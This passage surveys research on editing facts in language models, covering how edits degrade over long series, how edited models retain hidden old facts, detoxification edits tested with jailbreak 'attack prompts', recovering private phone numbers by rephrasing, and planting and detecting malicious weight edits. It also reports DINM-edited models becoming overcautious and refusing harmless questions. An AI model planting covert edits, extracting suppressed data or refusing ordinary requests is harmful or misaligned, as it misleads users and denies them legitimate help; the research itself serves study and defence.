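The paper's text gives an average reliability of 9.3% for the methods other than fine-tuning, but the results in its table average 9.3% only when fine-tuning is included. The other five methods averaged less than 3%. FT-M kept the most edits but changed most answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged because it almost never applied its edits.

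Meng and colleagues made their 10,000 successful MEMIT edits all at once, so their result does not contradict MEMIT's failure here. When Yang and colleagues varied the batch size, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. In a run of five batches of 20, reliability on the first batch started high and fell as later batches were added. MEND failed at every batch size. Its editor learns to change the original model, but after a few edits the model's weights are no longer the ones the editor was trained on.

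### Damage to the rest of the model

Long series of edits also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, ACL 2026) compared scores on four general benchmarks before and after editing Llama-3.1-8B. The average fell from 60.9% to 20.0% with ROME and to 19.3% with MEMIT. On TriviaQA, the score fell from 51.8% to almost zero with both methods. GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone, did not change the average.

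Gu and colleagues (EMNLP 2024) were among the earlier researchers who found that edits can weaken reasoning, language inference and question answering, according to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2024) described a decline that is gradual at first and then catastrophic.

*Rebuilding ROME* (EMNLP 2024) traced part of the sudden collapse to a fault in the original code, which used the subject's key inconsistently. ROME's formula divides by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, which is always positive if both k∗ are the same vector. If the code uses two different versions of the key, the divisor can be close to zero, which produces a very large change to the weights. Fixing this does not prevent the gradual damage, since the repaired version is the one that scored 0.1% in the table above.

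Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, identify another cause, the growth of the edited matrix. If C is the identity matrix, one ROME-style edit changes the squared size of W, meaning the sum of its squared entries, as follows:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v∗‖² − ‖Wk∗‖²) / ‖k∗‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value v∗ is longer than the old output Wk∗. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where W is the identity matrix and k∗ = (1, 0), writing v∗ = (0, 1) leaves the squared size at 2, but writing v∗ = (0, 3) raises it to 10. In practice, the search for v∗ finds longer vectors when the matrix is larger, and writing these vectors enlarges the matrix further. The researchers prove that this feedback can produce exponential growth, and their measurements on Llama-3 and GPT-J fit an exponential curve closely.

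### AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts each change to directions that the old facts do not use.

1. Collect the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Break K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that shows how strongly the keys use that direction. Put the directions with eigenvalues near zero into a matrix Û and compute P = ÛÛᵀ.
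3. Replace the planned change Δ with ΔP.

P removes the part of any vector that lies along the directions in use, so PK₀ = 0. It follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every preserved key gives the same output as before. Suppose that all preserved keys are multiples of (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) is then free, and P turns a new key (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). An edit can still give the new key any output it needs by acting on the second coordinate alone, and the output for (1, 0) does not change. An unused direction of this kind left ROME's formula without an inverse on OPT-13B, but AlphaEdit depends on having some. If the new key were itself a multiple of (1, 0), P would reduce it to zero and the method could not write the edit at all.

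The full formula for the change is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

R and K₁ mean the same as in MEMIT, I is the identity matrix, and Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits. The method only penalises changes to earlier edits, so it protects them less strongly than the original facts.

The guarantee is only approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat any up to 0.01 as zero. It also covers only the sampled keys. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B's locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, although this was still better than with any other method they compared.

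With the edits made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% reliability on CounterFact, against 65.7% for MEMIT, and 94.5% on ZsRE, against 34.6%. General abilities held steady up to 3,000 edits. The CounterFact measure checks only whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, not whether it would produce the new answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, matched these scores at 2,000 edits but could not get coherent text from the edited models. They found and fixed a bug in the text-generation code, which helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not tell whether another bug or the editing itself caused the remaining problem. A high score on the probability measure therefore does not guarantee that an edited model can still generate coherent text.

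Suresh and Hariharan also extended the series to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested scored between 48% and 50% on CounterFact, no better than guessing. At 10,000, Llama-3-8B had recovered to 69.4% and GPT-J to 97.8%. Such a recovery is hard to explain if the edits had erased the facts. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact.

Their other tests show clearer signs of damage. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Correcting enough facts can therefore weaken a model's safety training, even when none of the edits target it.

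How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B (99.8%) but failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3 (both below 50%). Gemma-2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers, which may violate the method's assumption that a change to the matrix has a proportional effect.

### Tens of thousands of edits and more

Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), a method by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, directly limits the growth of the weights. It first makes some trial edits on the original model to find the usual length of v∗, then rescales every later v∗ to that length. This stops the feedback and keeps the size of the matrix within a limit. They tested it with 20,877 CounterFact edits and about 19,000 ZsRE edits, made one at a time. On Llama-3, NAS reached 98.0% reliability on CounterFact and 93.2% on ZsRE, while MEMIT reached 51.0% and 1.0%.

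Other methods return to the gradient, as fine-tuning does, but control its scale. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, study a step that they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the method takes a vector z, made up of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, and computes

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

where m and σ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. It then solves for a small weight change from the rescaled vectors. Early edits improve the estimates of m and σ, so they make later edits easier. The researchers tested this by running only the second half of a series, and those edits succeeded less often than when the first half had come before them.

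StableEdit, the paper's own method, adds warm-up edits and corrects for correlations between gradient entries. After 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reliability was 72.4%, compared with 24.9% before editing. Another series ran to two million edits. In a shorter series on Mistral-7B, removing the normalization cut reliability from 78.9% to 39.1%. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, so the edits made without normalization seem to have had almost no effect, although the paper calls this result a collapse.

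There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Llama-3's locality score rose from 38.9% to 53.8% over the 500,000 edits. A measure of how much stayed the same could not rise above its value for the original model, so this score must measure agreement with reference answers, a practice that Liu, Xu and colleagues criticise. The unedited models in the NAS and StableEdit studies also scored about 36% on ZsRE's new answers, whereas an unedited model scored 3% when Ren and colleagues had it generate answers freely. The models differ, but the gap suggests that the longest series of edits have not yet been tested with the kind of scoring that Yang and colleagues used.

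Other recent proposals combine several protections. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) chooses different layers for different edits and uses a projection that needs no sample of earlier knowledge. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) replays old edits and trains the model on preferences between outputs, so that it does not overfit to the wording of each edit.

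### Keeping the edits outside the model

Three papers at ACL 2026 avoid accumulated weight changes by storing the edits separately. LightEdit, the method of Jung, Lee and Lim, looks up the five stored facts closest to a question. A classifier drops those that are not relevant, and the rest go into the prompt. If none remain, the original model answers as usual. LightEdit also makes the old answer less likely by adjusting the score of the first token:

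log p′(x₁) = log p(x₁ | new facts, question) − α·ℓ

Here ℓ is the log-probability that the model gives the first token of the old answer without the new facts, and α is 0.2.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits, LightEdit had 95.4% reliability and 99.7% locality, and its scores on general benchmarks were unaffected. Without the classifier, locality fell to 46.1%, so most of the protection comes from filtering out facts that don't apply. The unedited model scored 28.5% on the new answers, which again suggests that the metric gives partial credit for matching tokens.

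Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, store edits as small trained modules that adjust the model's internal state. Their method, RILKE, compares the state produced by a question with the states saved for each edit and activates the closest match's module if the match is close enough. Similar edits share a module to save memory. To make edits work on reworded questions, they train each module to give the same output when they add random noise to the state. GRACE also matches questions by internal state, but without this training.

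In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the model once to use edits, then store each new fact in several forms. They also introduce CRAFT, a dataset that researchers can keep updating with real changes in the world, so that tests do not rely on invented or outdated facts.

### How far weight editing can go

Ren and colleagues argue that weight editing has a built-in limit. A layer's internal states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let σₖ measure the variation along direction k across n inputs, and let cₖ be the shift that an edit causes in that direction. The shift relative to the normal variation is

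Rₖ = √n·|cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ is about 57 million times the smallest. The same absolute shift is therefore about 57 million times larger relative to σ in the weakest direction than in the strongest. In the worst case, these shifts add up with every edit.

This shows that some directions are fragile, but not that the model relies on them. Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and say that a large Rₖ does not by itself mean failure. Across a series of edits, a higher typical Rₖ correlated with lower reliability for ROME (rank correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant, so the account explains the two older methods better than it explains AlphaEdit, which was designed to avoid their faults.

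Their experiments are stronger evidence because the models generated answers freely and another model judged those answers by their meaning. The next table compares their result for AlphaEdit with those of other studies, all on ZsRE.

| Study | Model | Edits in the series | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 94.5 |
| Jung, Lee and Lim | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 91.4 |
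| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 86.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 0.0 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3 | about 19,000, one at a time | 22.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the full dataset | 69.5 |

AlphaEdit is clearly more durable than ROME or MEMIT, but its results vary too widely for any one figure to predict how it would do on a new model. It also scored only 8.6% on portability in the study by Ren and colleagues.

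SCR, a simple alternative that retrieves stored facts and puts them in the prompt, beat every weight-editing method tested. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it reached 90% reliability and 45.3% portability after a series of edits, compared with 46% and 7.6% for AlphaEdit. SCR's locality score of 15.5% matched the unedited model's, so it did no measurable harm, while AlphaEdit's fell to 8%. SCR answers more slowly because the system has to search its store and read a longer prompt each time.

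Reasoning models also failed in a way that short-answer tests would miss. An edited model could produce the right next token but often returned to the old fact as it continued its written reasoning. Sometimes it generated a plausible explanation to reconcile the old and new facts.

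## What edits change inside the model, and what this means for safety

When an edited reasoning model reverts to the old fact halfway through its answer, it must still contain that fact in some form. This may not matter much for the name of a former prime minister, but it matters a great deal when the edit was meant to remove a phone number or a dangerous instruction, because someone may try to extract it.

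### Whether edits replace old facts or hide them

Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this for ROME and MEMIT. If an edit overwrites a fact, deleting part of the edited matrix should not bring the fact back. The researchers therefore searched for weights whose deletion would restore the old answers. They used a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ, and ran the model with

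Ŵ ⊙ K

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A zero in the mask deletes a weight and does not return it to its value before the edit.

For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits, each with its own edited matrix. Training pushed the mask to make the old answer about 20 times as likely as the new one, to delete no more than about a tenth of the matrix, and to keep the model's output close to the original model's. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch and masked one of the edited layers. They then tested the masks on edits not used in training. The last two columns show how often the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

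| Method | Model | Weights deleted from the layer (%) | Before masking (%) | After masking, unseen edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 |

The ROME mask also worked on relation types absent from its training, reversing 77% of such edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. One mask cannot contain the answers to facts it was not trained on, so most of the old answers must have survived in the model. This is plausible because ROME edits only one layer. Recovery was incomplete, with the masked model's top prediction matching the original model's for 60% to 78% of the unseen edits.

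To see how an edit hides a fact, Kholmovaia and colleagues measured how much each layer added to each answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution about 35 times larger than normal, and attention in later layers then amplified this signal. The later feed-forward layers behaved much the same for the old fact as for the new one. The mask removed the surge in attention. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them, and that this is why edits fail to reach related facts.

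They also left the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. ROME evidently relies on the masked weights. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from losing part of the layer. The researchers did not test AlphaEdit or trained editors such as MEND, which may change models differently.

### Surface compliance

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the model's behaviour to look for hidden facts. They call it "surface compliance" when an edited model gives the new answer in free text but does not choose it when offered both the new and old answers. For example, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene. An edit inserts the correct answer, John Russell Hind, and a multiple-choice question then offers both names.

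One version of the test offers only the old and new answers, and another adds "I am uncertain / not sure". The version used affects the scores, but the paper does not specify which one produced the multiple-choice figures below.

They made 1,000 ZsRE edits with each of three weight editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which learns to edit by reinforcement learning), and UltraEdit (which needs no training). In a second round they replaced the same facts with false ones, such as another astronomer's name for 14 Irene, and in a third they restored the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave or chose the answer inserted in the latest round.

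| Editor | Free text, exact match | Multiple choice, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The problem is clearest with RLEdit. In free text, its edits made the new answer about 3,500 times as likely as the old one on average, yet the model chose the new answer in fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions. RLEdit's lead over the unedited model may not be real, because the unedited model's average score ranged from 38% to 51% when Gu and colleagues varied the wording, the order of the answers and the "uncertain" option.

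AlphaEdit did as well in multiple choice as in free text, so surface compliance is a fault of particular editors, not of weight editing in general. AlphaEdit may still suppress the old fact rather than replace it, because a model that suppresses the old answer strongly enough would also choose the new one.

When the prompt included text supporting the old answer, the share of new answers from a model edited with AlphaEdit fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same kind of text. A user can therefore override an edit by arguing for the old fact in the prompt. This does not show that the edit was shallow, because models normally follow information in the prompt, and in-context editing depends on this.

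Gu and colleagues attribute the lower scores in rounds 2 and 3 to traces left by conflicting edits, but their design allows other explanations. The second round inserted false answers, which may be harder to insert even into an unedited model. By the third round the model had received 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit is known to do more damage as edits accumulate.

### Detoxification

Researchers have also tried to edit out harmful behaviour, which is harder to specify than a fact. ROME and MEMIT need a named subject, which a request for help with a crime may not have. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2024) therefore introduces DINM, a method that works from a single example consisting of a harmful request, an unsafe reply and a safe one.

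DINM first finds the layer where the model's internal states for the two replies differ most:

ℓ = argmax ‖h(safe) − h(unsafe)‖

DINM then takes a few steps of gradient descent on the second feed-forward matrix of that layer to make the safe reply more likely. A penalty limits how much the model's answer to an ordinary request changes. DINM also appends a sentence to every user message, asking the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

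To test it, the researchers combined 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 "attack prompts", texts designed to get past a model's safety training. They used a trained classifier to judge whether each reply was safe. The next table shows the average percentage of safe replies over five tests, including questions and attack prompts not used in the edit.

| Condition | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
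|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence, no edit | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit, no added sentence | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Both, but editing a random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| Both (full DINM) | 88.6 | 96.6 |

One example improved the model's replies across many kinds of request, a much broader effect than most factual edits have. But the added sentence, which changes nothing inside the model, produced about half of the full improvement by itself. The edit also made the models too cautious and their replies more repetitive. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, an edited model typically replied with an apology and a statement that it had no opinions.

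Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the source of the harmful output, while two standard training methods only bypass it. Their evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier they trained to measure how "toxic" the weights were. In Mistral-7B, the toxicity of the edited region fell by 2.72% after DINM and hardly changed after the other methods. This internal change is small compared with the large change in behaviour, and they describe the mechanism as hypothetical. A simpler explanation is that the edit made the model refuse more often, which would also account for the refusals of harmless questions. The results therefore show that the model's output changed, but not that it lost the ability to produce harmful text.

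### Private data

When a model has memorised private data, the purpose of editing is to remove it. In *DEPN* (EMNLP 2023), Wu, Li and colleagues adapted the search for knowledge neurons to secrets that span several tokens. They trained BERT on Enron emails and selected 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. Their method scores each neuron by its effect on the probability of the whole phone number, then sets the activations of the 200 highest-scoring neurons to zero.

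They measured the risk of a leak by a number's "exposure":

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

R is the set of possible numbers, and the rank is the secret's position when the model orders them from most to least likely. A secret ranked first among 1,024 possible numbers has an exposure of 10, and exposure falls by 1 each time the rank doubles.

The edit reduced average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted other emails. A BERT model not trained on the emails scored 1.58, so a typical number still ranked roughly 300 times higher in the edited model. Switching off 200 random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, so about half of the edit's reduction did not depend on which neurons were chosen.

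The effect also depended on the wording. With "Contact me at", the phrase that came before the numbers in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "You can call me at", it fell only from 13.04 to 12.84. When the researchers tried to protect 1,000 numbers at once, exposure barely changed (8.32 to 8.03) and general performance got worse. The edit made some numbers harder to extract, but its dependence on wording suggests that it did not remove them. Someone who tried several phrasings could still recover much of the protected information.

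Training with added noise, a standard privacy technique, reduced the exposure score to 3.12, but it took nearly twice as long as ordinary training and made the model less accurate. Developers also have to use it before they discover a leak, which is the practical reason for trying to edit the model afterwards.

### Bias after editing

Locality scores count every unintended change equally, though some do more harm than others. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (EMNLP 2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues made 3,516 edits to facts about people, such as their gender, citizenship or field of work. They edited GPT-J with fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, and four other models with MEMIT.

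Editing one fact about a person often made models less accurate about another. Before any edit, GPT-J identified the person's field of work correctly in 24% of the cases used to test gender edits. After an edit to the person's gender, this fell to 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. The same kind of edit with MEMIT lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in Mistral-instruct but only 6 in Llama-2-chat.

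Three people also compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. After one edit, GPT-J described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Edits to people's field of work had almost no effect on sexism, so general damage from editing cannot explain the increase. But most of the gender edits changed men to women, because the source dataset contains mostly men, and the study cannot show whether changing women to men would do similar harm.

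Halevy and colleagues point out that such edits are needed in practice, for example when a transgender woman's details change. A developer who checked only that the model gave the new gender would miss the insulting descriptions.

### Malicious edits and how to undo them

Anyone who can change a model's weights can plant false or harmful content in it. Editing the weights this way takes little compute, and the edited model can still behave normally on most other questions. The risk is mainly with models whose weights can be downloaded, because anyone can alter and redistribute them. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) calls for models that resist tampering and for ways to detect and neutralise edits.

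In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), published at NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, Youssef and colleagues present a detector that uses a model's internal representations to decide whether a fact the model produces came from an edit. According to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the detector needs only the edited model, which helps users who have no clean copy to compare it with. But it judges one fact at a time, so users have to know which facts to check. In later work, Youssef's group tries to read the edited relation and the new answer directly from the model.

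Kholmovaia and colleagues suggest why classifiers can detect edits. If different edits all produce the same surge in attention, a classifier can learn to recognize it.

Once someone has found an edit, the next task is to undo it. One approach breaks the edited matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts of different strengths. Youssef's group found that edits are concentrated in the strongest parts, so deleting these moves the model back towards its original answers. This also deletes every useful correction stored there.

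Jiang and colleagues try to undo only selected edits, in three steps:

1. Separate the strongest parts of the matrix from the rest, and leave the rest alone.
2. Multiply each entry of the u and v vectors in the strong parts by its own "gate", a number between 0 and 1, then rescale the vectors to their former length.
3. Train the gates so that, for the facts to be undone, the model answers as it would with all the strong parts deleted. A penalty discourages changes to internal states at any token except the last one of the subject's name.

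The third step uses the heavily cut model as a stand-in for the original, which the researchers assume is unavailable. They tested the method on edits made with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SimIE, and report that it can reverse chosen edits and preserve others when the number of edits is moderate. The method cannot find malicious edits itself, so any that the detector misses stay in the model.

Kholmovaia and colleagues' mask works without a list of edited facts, but it removes good edits along with bad ones. Training it also requires the original model and many sample edits. The team suggests the same mask could lock a model against new edits. That might stop a careless user, but an attacker with full control of the weights could presumably remove the mask or edit another layer.

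The survival of old facts after an edit helps defenders only when they want to restore those facts. If a developer has used ROME to hide harmful information, the techniques that repair a sabotaged model could also recover that information. None of these studies tried to reverse a DINM edit, so it is unclear whether detoxification is equally easy to undo.

### The case against editing facts

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Findings of EMNLP 2023), Pinter and Elhadad object to editing as a way to make models factual, however well the methods work. They argue that training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so it will repeat a mistake if enough people have written it down. It may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Correcting individual facts changes neither tendency and may encourage people to trust the model as a reference work.

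Their title refers to the problem of scale. They estimate that there are over 100 million notable facts, and many change every day. Developers would have to choose which ones to update, and would favour popular subjects. Edits could also damage obscure facts, which nobody would think to test.

Keeping related facts consistent after an edit is also difficult. Even in symbolic databases, working out everything that must change after one update can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Pinter and Elhadad therefore expect editing to update related facts only approximately. Some questions also have no correct answer to insert. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question rather than name a different agency.

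According to Gu and colleagues, UltraEdit has made on the order of a million edits, so scale is less of a technical barrier than it seemed in 2023, although UltraEdit's low multiple-choice scores cast doubt on how well its edits work. Later evidence more strongly supports the objection about consistency, because edited models still often fail to reflect the consequences of an edit.

Pinter and Elhadad prefer systems that look facts up in an outside source, because developers can update the source like a database and users can check it. They concede that a model may still answer from outdated knowledge instead of the retrieved text, and that it can be hard to tell which one an answer came from. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, retrieval still beat every weight-editing method.

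They do accept editing as a tool for studying models and checking their robustness. The mask experiment, for example, used thousands of edits to learn how models retrieve facts. There is also a reasonable case for making a few urgent corrections to a model that its developer controls and can retest. Such a correction can work even if the old fact survives in the model, provided its return would harm nobody.
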